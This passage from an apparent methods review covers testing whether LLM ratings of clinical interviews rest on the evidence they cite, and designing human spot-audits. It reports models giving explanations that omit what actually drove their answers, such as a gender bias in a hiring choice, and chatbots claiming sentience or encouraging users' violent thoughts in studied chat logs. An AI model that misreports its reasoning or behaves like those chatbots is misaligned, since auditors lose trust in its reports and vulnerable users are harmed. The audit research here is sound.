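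The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and in 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else. The paper's abstract says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. This goes further than the experiment supports, because the 57% is how often the model cited a document that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, and ordinary documents have no such alterations. Wallat and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not examine the model's internal states, so they could not confirm that it reached its answer the same way both times.

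Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control. They ran each question with and without the planted words and measured the difference in citation rates. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of this answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the article on Ledger was still available.

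They also asked whether training a model to answer correctly teaches it to cite faithfully. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other teams had trained from it by rewarding correct final answers. The table shows how often each model moved its citation to a passage it had previously ignored. The control rate was zero in every cell.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
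|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the base model's rate on Wikipedia questions as about one citation in seven. That fits two of the three collections, but the three together give 12.9%, or about one in eight. The training made no reliable difference. Search-R1 and ReSearch were sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than the base model. R-Search was worse on all four collections, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller one. The agents normally run their own searches, but here they all received the same five passages.

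The rewards used to train these agents didn't depend on which passage they cited. Cheah (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded two small models for disclosing the factors that affected their decisions. The models' scores on one faithfulness measure rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and the gains extended to tasks outside the training data. A team that wants faithful citations therefore can't assume that a more accurate model will provide them.

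The control also showed that this kind of test can mislead if it counts citations attached to other statements. When Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, the model cited that passage somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without the planted words, it did so every time, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected passages it was already citing. The 55% in the earlier study may have a similar problem if Wallat and colleagues counted such citations.

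The results of both studies can be read more charitably, because a model that cites a passage containing the words of the claim may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan raise this possibility but did not check any cases by hand. This ambiguity would be a bigger problem in an interview. If a researcher adds "I barely slept" to the end of a participant's turn about work, the participant has now reported poor sleep in that turn, so citing it is correct. For transcripts, it is better to remove or change the evidence than to add text.

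### Removing the quotation

Removal tests compare the probability that a model gives a rating before and after part of the transcript disappears. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of tests for models that cite evidence, set out the two standard measures. Applied to a rating, they are:

comprehensiveness = P(rating | full transcript) − P(rating | transcript without the quotation)

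sufficiency = P(rating | full transcript) − P(rating | quotation alone)

High comprehensiveness means the rating depended on the quotation. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low value is the good one. It means the quotation alone leads the model to nearly the same rating.

Suppose a model gives a sleep rating of 3 with a probability of 0.90 on the full transcript, 0.85 without the cited quotation and 0.40 on the quotation alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. Removing the quotation barely changes the probability of a 3, and the model would usually give a different score on the quotation alone. The rating therefore appears to depend mostly on other parts of the transcript. The table compares this result with two others.

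| Full transcript | Without the quotation | Quotation alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 | The rating rests mainly on something else |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.05 | The rating rests on the quotation |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.02 | The transcript contains other evidence just as good |

Comprehensiveness can also be negative, if the model becomes more confident once its own evidence has gone.

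These values need a baseline, because removing any text can change a prediction. DeYoung and colleagues measured how far a model's confidence fell when they removed words in order of importance. On pairs of short sentences, it fell by an average of 0.437 when they ranked the words using LIME, a method that finds influential words by repeatedly altering the text. It still fell by 0.081 when the order was random. A test on transcripts should therefore also remove uncited passages of similar length.

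Their results on film reviews show that more plausible evidence can have less influence on the prediction. One method ranked words by the model's attention weights, which are internal numbers that set how much each word contributes to later calculations. Its rankings agreed better than LIME's with the words that people had marked as evidence (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect). But removing LIME's words reduced the model's confidence by 0.187, compared with 0.129 for the attention method's words.

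### Problems with removal tests

Interviews often repeat the same evidence. A participant who sleeps badly may mention it five times, and the interviewer's follow-up questions repeat it. Removing one mention then changes the rating little, even if the model relied on that mention, as in the bottom row of the table. The remedy is to remove every passage about the symptom, including the interviewer's questions, and then restore the passages one at a time.

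Edited text can also look unnatural. Deleting turn 2 leaves a question about sleep unanswered, and keeping only "I barely slept" gives the model three words instead of an interview. The probability of 0.40 in the example may partly result from that unusual input. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) reports that texts with erased or masked words were often unlike those an instruction-tuned Gemma model normally handles, while fluent rewrites were not. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) recommends training the model on texts with missing words so that it is used to such input, but researchers who rent a commercial model usually can't do that.

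Commercial providers often withhold their models' probabilities too. Researchers can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but small effects take many runs to measure. With 50 runs on each version of the transcript, the fall from 0.90 to 0.85 would have a margin of error of about 0.13 either way. Detecting it reliably would take about 700 runs per version, whereas 50 would clearly show a fall from 0.90 to 0.30. Even at 50 runs, testing three versions of all eight items in 189 interviews takes 226,800 calls, so most projects could test only a sample.

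Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, use removal to produce answers as well as to test them. They call an explanation unsound if it cites factors that had no influence on the answer, and incomplete if it omits factors that did. Their method has a model answer and explain its answer, deletes everything in the input that the explanation did not cite as an influence, and asks again in a fresh conversation, so that the deleted material cannot affect the new answer.

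They tested this on questions with a planted hint, such as a remark that the user likes one of the options. When a hint changed the answer, the models' explanations seldom mentioned it. In an interview, a leading question such as "So you've been having trouble sleeping most nights?" could have the same effect as a hint. Luo and colleagues then compared how much each part of the input affected the answer with how often the explanation cited it as a reason. Their method raised the correlation between the two from 0.274 to 0.873 for Qwen3.5-9B.

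For clinical ratings, the equivalent is to have the model rate the item again using only the passages it cited. The second rating depends on those passages, but it may differ from the first and may be worse. For example, if the model did not cite "one bad night a week", it makes the second rating without that counter-evidence.

### Editing the cited fact

Researchers can change the cited fact instead of deleting it, which avoids unnatural gaps, and have the model rate the transcript again. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) presents this as a more general form of the removal test, with less of the bias that comes from deleting text. Wallat and colleagues list it as a condition that faithful citations should meet but did not test it.

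In the invented excerpt, changing "bad" to "good" tests a model that rated sleep 1 and cited "one bad night a week". The participant now has six bad nights a week, or twelve in a fortnight, so the rating should rise to 3. If the model still answers 1, it did not base its rating on the cited words.

Two other edits would help explain the mistaken 3. A researcher could replace "I barely slept" with "I slept a bit badly" and, in a separate copy, replace the interviewer's "most nights" with "some nights". If only the second edit lowers the rating, the 3 came from the interviewer's question, and the model cited the participant's words afterwards. If neither edit changes the rating, the model may have used both phrases or neither, and the researcher should change both in the same copy.

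*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) turns this idea into a score for systems that match patients to clinical trials. The system lists the facts its decision depends on, such as a kidney test within the permitted range. A program changes those facts in the patient's record, and the system decides again. The pivotal flip rate is the share of cases in which the decision changes, and a faithful system should score 1.

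The paper's own system, VERDICT, scores 1 by design. Language models translate the trial's rules and the patient's record into logical statements, and a solver derives the decision from them. A PHQ-8 project could similarly have the model extract the number of days with a problem and have a program convert days to points. The score would then depend only on the extracted number. But the model's general impression could still influence that number, for example if it read "I barely slept" as 12 days out of the last 14. VERDICT has the same limitation, because its guarantee covers the logical statements but not their translation from text.

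Edits also need a control, because models sometimes change their answers when only the wording changes. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) kept the facts of human-rights cases fixed and replaced the article of law that the model had to apply. Depending on the model, 31.0% to 58.6% of verdicts changed. When they only paraphrased the question, which they did for five of the models, 13.8% to 23.3% changed, so the changes in the first test cannot all be attributed to the law.

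An unchanged verdict in that experiment is not always a failure, because two articles can lead to the same outcome. Similarly, changing "one bad night a week" to "two bad nights a week" should leave a sleep rating at 1, since two and four days in a fortnight fall in the same band. The edit has to be large enough that the codebook requires a different score.

If editing turn 2 changes the rating, that does not prove that the original turn influenced the original rating. The turn may have had an effect only because the edit made it more striking. Editing tests are therefore better at ruling out the influence of cited evidence than at confirming it.

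### Lin's 880 raters

Lin studied what influences a rating apart from the participant's words. The study did not test cited quotations, but it resembles a large editing experiment that keeps the interview the same and changes everything around it. Each of 11 open models read either the participant's speech alone or the whole conversation, under five sets of instructions. The models wrote no reasoning, and Lin read the probability of each possible answer directly. A removal test also needs these probabilities.

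As reported in the opening section, the choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in total scores across the 189 interviews, and stable differences between participants explained 10.5%. Differences in how models reacted to answer formats explained another 15.8%. Even counting every component that involves the participant, participants account for at most 31% of the variance, and the rater alone accounts for 69%. In a second set of 86 interviews, the model explained 26.2% and the participants 13.0%.

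In some versions, the models answered with letters, where A meant "not at all" and D meant "nearly every day". The order of the letters was one of the strongest influences, though it had no clinical meaning. Reversing it changed the share of participants flagged by a median of 21 percentage points, and by as much as 85. Quotations from the interview could not reveal this influence, because the letter order is part of the prompt.

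The instruction to rate only explicitly reported symptoms lowered the median share flagged by 27 points in the first set and by 31 in the second. The experiment can't show whether the models had been inferring symptoms from thin evidence, because the same instruction also told them to score undiscussed symptoms as "not at all", and that rule alone would lower many scores.

The models also ranked participants slightly better than chance from the interviewer's speech alone. Lin measured this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a rater gives a randomly chosen participant who screened positive on the questionnaire a higher score than a randomly chosen participant who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The median AUC was 0.75 across all 880 raters, which had the participant's speech.

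Given only the interviewer's speech, the models had a median AUC of 0.59. Lin had predicted a value above 0.60. An early analysis gave 0.61 because it omitted one model with faulty output, and correcting the fault brought the median below 0.60.

In a related comparison, giving raters the whole conversation instead of only the participant's speech changed a median of 11% of screening decisions, so the interviewer's words can affect ratings even when the participant's words are present. Some of these changes may be improvements, since "yes" means little without its question. But a rater that cites only the participant may also have used the interviewer's words.

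Lin's results on consistency fit the idea of a general impression. Each rater's eight symptom scores tended to rise and fall together (median Cronbach's alpha 0.91, where 1 is perfect consistency), but raters with more consistent scores were no more accurate. Lin points out that a model can apply one overall impression, right or wrong, to all eight symptoms. If a model does this, attaching a quotation to each item would make one judgement look like eight independent findings.

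A project that checks evidence should therefore test the exact model, prompt and answer format it will use, and repeat the tests when any of them changes. The results do not show that the models would have cited unfaithful quotations, or that 30% of any one person's score came from the choice of model. Requiring quotations might also have changed the scores. Lin used models with at most 21 billion parameters and no written reasoning, so larger models that reason before answering may depend less on such details. No clinicians rated the same transcripts, so the study cannot show whether people would have agreed more.

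### Whether an auditor needs faithfulness

There is a reasonable case that auditors can ignore faithfulness. If the whole transcript and the codebook allow only a 1 for sleep, a rating of 1 is justified however the model reached it, and another reader can confirm that. Researchers rarely test whether the line a human coder underlined was what persuaded the coder. A checker can also judge whether the evidence supports each rating, whereas faithfulness tests need repeated runs and leave room for interpretation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests do not suit language models' explanations of their own answers, partly because asking for an explanation can change the answer.

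The opposing argument is that unfaithful evidence hides the causes of systematic error. Luo and colleagues reprint an example in which GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of runs. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and left their qualities unchanged, it preferred the other candidate, now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations mentioned skills and age but never gender, and each would have seemed sensible when read alone.

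The same thing could happen with PHQ-8 ratings. An earlier section showed that "three or four nights a week" fits either a 1 or a 2. If a model gives women a 2 and men a 1 for these words, the quotation supports both ratings, so checking support won't reveal the bias. To find it, someone has to compare the groups, or change the participant's sex and run the model again. Missing ratings can hide a similar problem. A model might return null for men and search harder for evidence from women. Every score would then have a good quotation, but the data as a whole would be biased.

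Whether the cited evidence produced the rating matters more when the codebook leaves more freedom. If the full transcript determines the score, thoroughly checking whether it supports the rating will catch an error, whatever caused it. If the codebook permits inference, allows several scores or lets the model abstain, hidden influences can decide the outcome even when every rating is supported. Most PHQ-8 ratings from ordinary interviews are of this second kind, because people rarely say how often a symptom occurs. Support is enough to defend any one of these ratings, but not a comparison between groups.

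Explanations have some use in finding such influences. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answers to related questions. Across 18 leading models, the explanations removed 11% to 37% of the observer's errors. They helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own behaviour. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, and the tests did not involve clinical interviews.

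A practical compromise is to check whether the cited evidence supports each rating, and to test faithfulness on a sample of transcripts before the study begins. The edits made to those transcripts should target the influences that would do the most damage, such as the participant's sex, how much they talk and how the interviewer words the questions. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because almost every method would fail. A project can instead report how often its ratings changed when the cited fact changed, and how often they changed when only the wording changed.

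## Human spot-audits

People need to check some ratings themselves to measure a judge model's error rates and to find failures that are hard for any program to detect. In a spot-audit, they review a sample of ratings with the cited evidence and use the results to estimate how many of the remaining ratings have the same faults.

### Running an audit

At least two people should review each case independently, and both must know the codebook. Some codes also require clinical training. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had raters look for several behaviours in chatbot replies to distressed Reddit users, including endorsement, which means agreeing with the user's account of who or what is to blame. A majority vote of lay raters caught only 60% of the endorsement cases that both clinically trained annotators had identified. Lay auditors would therefore have marked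 many correct endorsement labels as wrong.

Training can narrow the gap, but it takes time. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026) had 27 students who had studied psychology or counselling check a model's ratings of therapy transcripts. The students attended workshops on each measure and worked 15 to 17 hours each, more than 400 hours in all. Three students rated each item for the simpler measures, and six did so for rapport and emotions. The students checked the model's scores but not the evidence it gave for them.

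Reviewers should start with only the transcript and the codebook, without knowing the model's rating, the quotation it cited, the judge's verdict or whether the judge flagged the case. The review then takes five steps.

1. The reviewer rates the item and marks the passages for and against that rating. The software locks the answer.
2. The software shows the model's quotation in its place in the transcript. The reviewer checks the words, the speaker and the turn, and notes which ratings the quotation would allow.
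3. The software shows the model's rating, and the reviewer grades the support.
4. The reviewer compares the model's evidence with the passages marked in the first step and records any missing counter-evidence.
5. A second reviewer does the same separately, and a third settles any disagreement.

For the invented sleep rating, a completed form would look like this.

| Question | Possible answers | Reviewer's answer |
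|---|---|---|
| What rating would you give? | 0 to 3, or "cannot tell" | 1 |
| Does the quotation exist, with the right speaker and turn? | Yes or no | Yes |
| Does it support the model's rating of 3? | Full, partial or no support, or contradiction | No support: it concerns last winter |
| Is counter-evidence missing? | None, minor or major | Major: "one bad night a week" |

Disagreements will be common, as they were in the AnchorSIPS audit. The team should keep the first two reviewers' original answers after the third reviewer has decided, because agreement before discussion shows how clear the codebook is. If two reviewers differ because the codebook lacks a rule, the case should count as undecided until someone adds one.

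A published audit should state how the researchers drew the sample, what the reviewers saw and when, and how well the reviewers agreed before discussion. It should also report the counts for each question, with their uncertainty, and what happened to the failed cases. Planting a few failures among the real cases will show whether the reviewers are still paying attention.

### Why reviewers should rate first

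Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested what happens when people review a model's labels instead of making their own. They had 410 online workers assign themes to excerpts from community conversations, such as discussions of vaccination in New York. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B, which they could accept or ignore.

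In a study by Schroeder and colleagues, workers adopted the models' suggested labels so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly. When the researchers scored the models against these labels, the models' measured performance rose. An audit that shows reviewers the model's rating first can inflate its own results in the same way.

GPT-4's suggestions did not save time. On the New York excerpts, workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though an extra question about the suggestions may explain part of the difference. Workers also felt more confident when they had suggestions. The themes were subjective, and agreement among unaided workers was only poor to moderate, so the suggestions' effect may be weaker for codes with precise rules.

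Wrong suggestions can sway experts too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. An auditor who has just approved a long run of good quotations may similarly be too ready to approve a bad one.

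Participants in those experiments saw labels or suggestions without evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw a model's answer to each with its cited sources. They judged whether each source supported the model's answer and could then change their own. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

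In 48 cases, however, the physician's initial answer was right and the model's was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they found no source that supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supporting sources at random, so the questions on which a wrong answer had a convincing source may also be the ones on which physicians were least sure. But every physician had answered before seeing the model's answer, and many still switched to it. Rating first therefore does not prevent reviewers from being swayed, but it does preserve their unaided judgement. The audit should use that locked rating even if the reviewer later changes their mind.

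Displayed evidence sometimes helps people catch errors. In crowdsourced experiments reported in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), participants tended to judge a chatbot's incorrect claims about data as less accurate when the claims came with citations than when they came with code or no explanation. *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites a study that linked listing sources in answers to less overreliance. But *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) cites a study in which users accepted false claims more often when a language model supplied supporting evidence.

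The results may differ because some evidence makes errors easier to see. If a citation opens a calculation with a different result, the reader can easily tell that the number is wrong. But "I barely slept" can pass as good evidence of insomnia if the reader misses the words "last winter". According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. This is a reason to show each quotation inside the transcript rather than in a separate list.

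### How many cases to check

Suppose reviewers check 200 randomly chosen ratings and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 0.0149

An audit that finds no failures in 200 cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%, or 150 bad ratings in 10,000. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer. Fifty clean cases give a bound of 5.8%, and a team needs 299 clean cases to get the bound below 1%. A single failure among the 200 raises the bound to about 2.35%.

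This calculation assumes that the reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only 80%, the bound rises from 1.5% to 1.9%. It also assumes that the cases are independent. Checking all eight PHQ-8 ratings in each of 25 transcripts takes less time than checking one rating in each of 200, but a model that misreads the time period in one answer may do so throughout the interview. If failures within a transcript have a correlation of 0.2, the 200 ratings contain only as much information as 200 / (1 + 7 × 0.2), or 83, independent ones, which raises the bound to about 3.5%.

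When a judge model has sorted the ratings into passed and flagged, the team can draw a separate sample from each group. For example, if the judge passes 9,000 of 10,000 ratings and flags 1,000, reviewers could check 150 from each group.

| | Passed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Audited | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Unsupported in the audit | 6 (4%) | 105 (70%) | 111 |
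| Estimated unsupported ratings | 360 | 700 | 1,060 |

The estimated failure rate is 10.6%, or 1,060 of 10,000 ratings. The raw share in the audit, 111 of 300 or 37%, is far too high because flagged ratings make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the data. The judge's own figure of 10% is close to the estimate only by luck, because its errors nearly cancel. It wrongly flagged about 300 good ratings and missed about 360 bad ones, about a third of all failures.

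The 95% interval for the overall rate runs from about 7.7% to 13.5%. The share of failures the judge missed is much less certain, because it depends on six cases. The failure rate among passed ratings could plausibly be from 1.8% to 8.5%, so the judge may have missed between a fifth and half of the failures.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the passed group because it is larger. Auditing 238 passed and 62 flagged ratings would reduce the margin of error on the overall rate from 2.9 to 2.5 percentage points while keeping the total at 300. A simple random sample of 300 would have a margin of 3.5 points. Unlike the earlier formula for correcting judge error, sampling the two groups separately doesn't rely on error rates from another set of transcripts.

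### Ratings of "absent" and rare codes

A sample drawn from all the ratings consists mostly of the most common kind. In the study of medical visits described in the opening section, one author checked 120 questionnaire items and judged every one supported, but 79 of them were nulls rather than actual scores. Finding no failures in 120 items puts an upper bound of 2.5% on the failure rate. For the 41 actual scores, the bound is 7.0%, and it would be higher if failures cluster within visits, because all the items came from only 12 visits.

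When the model rates a symptom "absent" because nobody mentioned it, the reviewer has to search the whole transcript for anything the model overlooked. This takes longer than judging a quotation, and the failure rate may be very different. The audit should therefore sample "present", "denied" and "not mentioned" ratings separately and report a failure rate for each.

Rare codes need separate samples because a general audit will usually miss them. If a code applies to one message in 1,000, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no examples, so a model that never used the code would usually pass.

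Checking the messages that the model coded will reveal false alarms, but finding the ones it missed is much harder. If auditors read 3,000 randomly chosen uncoded messages and find no misses, the 95% upper bound on the share missed is still 0.1%, or 200 misses in a log of 200,000 uncoded messages. Sampling heavily where misses are likely is more efficient, such as among messages that scored just below the model's threshold, contain relevant keywords or received a different label from a second model. The team also needs a smaller random sample of the remaining messages, and must weight each group by its size when estimating the overall miss rate.

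### An audit of 391,562 chatbot messages

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 19 people who, by their own or their families' accounts, had suffered psychological harm in connection with chatbots. Some volunteered through a survey, and others came from a support group. The researchers kept only logs that showed evidence of delusions. These contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

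The team, which included a psychiatrist, read the logs and wrote a codebook of 28 codes. Some apply to users, such as expressing suicidal thoughts, and others to chatbots, such as claiming to be sentient. Gemini 3 Flash read each message with the three before it and scored each code from 0 to 10. A score of 7 or higher counted as positive for most codes, but Moore and colleagues raised the cutoff to 9 for the codes about harm and a few others, to reduce false alarms. By these labels, 15.5% of user messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages.

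The prompt, reprinted in the appendix, required the model to write a rationale, copy exact quotations from the message and then give the score. Each quotation had to be as short as possible but still enough on its own to show the code. However, the human check covered only the labels, so a correct label with a useless quotation would have counted as a success. The paper does not report how many quotations were exact or sufficient.

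For each code, Moore and colleagues took ten messages that the model had marked positive and ten random messages, 560 in all. Three raters judged each message without seeing the model's label. All seven raters were co-authors of the paper. The table compares the model's labels with the majority judgment of the raters.

| | All 560 | Random half | Flagged half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and humans both positive | 183 | 19 | 164 |
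| Only the model positive | 116 | 30 | 86 |
| Only the humans positive | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Both negative | 253 | 225 | 28 |
| Precision | 61.2% | 38.8% | 65.6% |
| Recall | 95.8% | 76.0% | 98.8% |
| Kappa | 0.566 | 0.448 | 0.264 |

The flagged half contains 30 messages that count as negative for the model, presumably because the final thresholds were stricter than those used to draw the sample.

Moore and colleagues describe the overall kappa of 0.566 as comparable to the 0.613 among the human raters. This description is somewhat generous because, as in the SourceCheckup comparison, a model that is only as good as a single rater should agree with the majority more than the raters agree with one another.

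The overall recall of 95.8% is also misleading, because half of the messages in the sample were chosen because they had been flagged. In the random half, the model missed 6 of the 25 messages that the human majority marked positive. In both halves, its main fault was applying codes too freely.

Agreement varied widely between codes. The model's kappa was 0.900 for users' expressions of isolation and 0.028 for chatbots' expressions of friendship. These figures are rough because each code was checked on 20 messages. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for chatbots' claims to abilities they lack. Kappa is 0.08 for the model and 0.45 among humans in the discussion of limitations, but 0.250 and 0.384 in the appendix.

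The appendix reviews examples of disagreement for the codes with low kappas. Five of them show how varied the causes are.

| Message | Model's label | The authors' comment |
|---|---|---|
| "Put the knife down if you can" | Chatbot discourages violence against others | Seems to concern self-harm |
| "Roger that, Commander Data" | Chatbot stresses its friendship with the user | Does not mention a relationship |
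| "She reads it", in an imagined scene | Chatbot reports that others admire the user | Hypothetical, with no explicit admiration |
| "I feel your feet on the Earth" | Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | Probably correct, though two of three raters said no |
| A restatement of the user's question about a script | Chatbot summarises the user's words | Perhaps correct, though all three raters said no |

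The first and third rows resemble failures in the earlier section on support, where a quotation concerned the wrong person or a hypothetical event. In the last two rows, the authors lean towards the model's answer over that of most or all of the human raters. A disagreement in an audit is therefore a reason to look again, but it does not by itself prove that the model was wrong.

Two authors read every message the model had coded as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, because these codes were sensitive. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages for suicidal thoughts (85.2%) and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts (61.7%), and used only the confirmed messages in their analyses. In the 560-message check, the human majority had confirmed 8 of 10 messages for each code, so that small sample did not show that the code for violent thoughts was much less reliable.

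Reading every flagged message removes false alarms but cannot find messages the model missed. The strict threshold will have excluded some, and Moore and colleagues point out that users may use euphemisms for suicide, so the 69 is best read as a minimum.

Some of the study's most serious findings combine a code that people reviewed in full with one they did not. The paper reports that chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases after users expressed them, although one passage gives 17%. People had confirmed the users' violent thoughts, but the model alone labelled the chatbots' replies. In the 560-message check, the human majority confirmed only 3 of the 10 messages the model had marked as facilitating violence. The raters agreed well on this code (kappa 0.880), so an unclear definition is unlikely to explain the low confirmation rate.

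The model may be more accurate on replies that directly follow a violent message. Reading the three messages after each of the 82 confirmed violent messages, at most 246 in total, would have shown whether it is. Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only to produce broad statistics or to select messages for people to review.

### Two smaller audits

*MATCHA* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) also kept its reviewers blind. It used a Qwen3 model to find posts on the Chinese platform Weibo that contained explicit evidence of a mental disorder, such as a diagnosis or a prescription. Three researchers then judged 100 posts the model had marked positive and 100 it had marked negative. By majority vote, 12 of the positives and 18 of the negatives were wrong. The false positives were mostly informational posts or posts by caregivers, while the false negatives more often involved indirect references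 to oneself or brief mentions of medication.

Jin and colleagues report a precision of 88.0% and a recall of 83.0%, but the recall applies only to a sample with equal numbers of posts that the model marked positive and negative. These figures imply that about 18% of the posts marked negative in the sample were actually positive. If the model marked 1,000 of 10,000 posts positive and these error rates held, it would find 880 true positives and miss 1,620 among the other 9,000 posts. Its recall would then be 880 out of 2,500, or 35%.

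In their work on EviDx, the diagnostic system mentioned earlier, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-5.2 pick out passages that supported the known diagnosis in written clinical cases. Three physicians then audited 515 of these passages from 100 cases. They rated a passage both relevant and useful in 91.8% of individual judgements, but 98.4% of the passages passed by majority vote. An audit should report both figures, because a majority vote hides a lone dissenter.

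The physicians also judged whether important evidence was missing. By majority vote, 83 cases had no gap, 13 had a minor gap, and none had a major one. The other four had no majority. With no major gaps found in 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The physicians saw the model's passages already highlighted, which may have made gaps harder to notice. Zeng and colleagues describe the review as a plausibility check and do not treat the passages as a gold standard.

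### What to do with a failed case

The right response depends on what the reviewers found.

| Finding | Next step |
|---|---|
| The reviewers' rating matches the model's, but the quotation is inadequate | Look for better evidence, both for and against |
| The reviewers' rating differs from the model's | Rate again without showing the first rating |
| The transcript cannot settle the rating | Withhold the rating and record the reason |
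| The passage suggests an urgent risk, such as suicide or violence | Send it to a clinician |

The sleep rating belongs in the second row. A fresh rating should give a 1, with "one bad night a week" as evidence.

An urgent case should go to a clinician even if the rating might be right. A model may rate suicidal thoughts as absent because the participant answered "not really", and the reviewers may be unable to show that the rating is wrong. In a study of old or anonymous transcripts, the team may be unable to contact the participant, so it should agree on a procedure for urgent cases before the audit begins.

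Correcting only the audited cases leaves most failures in the data. In the worked example, the reviewers found 111 failures, and about 950 remain. If people reviewed all 1,000 flagged ratings, they could correct about 700 failures and reduce the overall failure rate from 10.6% to 3.6%. About 360 failures would remain among the 9,000 ratings that the judge passed. If many failures have the same cause, such as confusing past and present symptoms, changing the prompt and rating every transcript again will be more effective than correcting individual ratings. The team then needs a new audit sample, because it used the old one to choose the change.

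### How dropping failures biases the data

Deleting every rating that fails a check can make the remaining ratings more accurate, as it did for one model's labels in the cancer-trial study described earlier. But the remaining ratings may no longer represent the people in the study.

Suppose a study compares low mood in two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, 400 people have low mood, and the model rates everyone correctly. People in the first group describe their symptoms fully and people in the second say less, so the check rejects 10% of the "present" ratings in the first group and 40% in the second. All the "absent" ratings pass because they rest on clear denials.

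| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| "Present" ratings left | 360 | 240 |
| "Absent" ratings left | 600 | 600 |
| Apparent rate of low mood | 37.5% | 28.6% |

The true rate is 40% in both groups. Dropping the failures makes both groups look healthier than they are and creates a difference of nine percentage points between them, even though every rating was correct.

A study should report how many ratings failed the check in each group and for each score, and run its main analysis with and without the failed ratings. If the conclusion changes, people should rate a random sample of the failed cases to find out whether those cases differ from the ones that passed.

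### Correcting a study's estimates

The share of unsupported ratings does not show how far off a study's results are. An unsupported score may still be right, and wrong scores may be too high or too low. Comparing the model's scores with the reviewers' own blind ratings shows the size and direction of the errors, which is another reason to collect those ratings.

For an average score, the correction adds the average difference between the reviewers' and the model's ratings:

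corrected average = model's average over all ratings + average of (reviewers' rating − model's rating)

With separate samples for passed and flagged ratings, the study calculates the average difference between the reviewers' scores and the model's in each group, and weights it by the group's share of the data. Suppose the model's average score over the 10,000 ratings is 1.20, and 90% of the ratings passed. Reviewers score passed ratings 0.02 points lower than the model on average, and flagged ratings 0.60 points lower. The correction is 0.9 × (−0.02) + 0.1 × (−0.60) = −0.078, which gives a corrected average of about 1.12. The uncertainty of the corrected average has to include the audit's sampling error.

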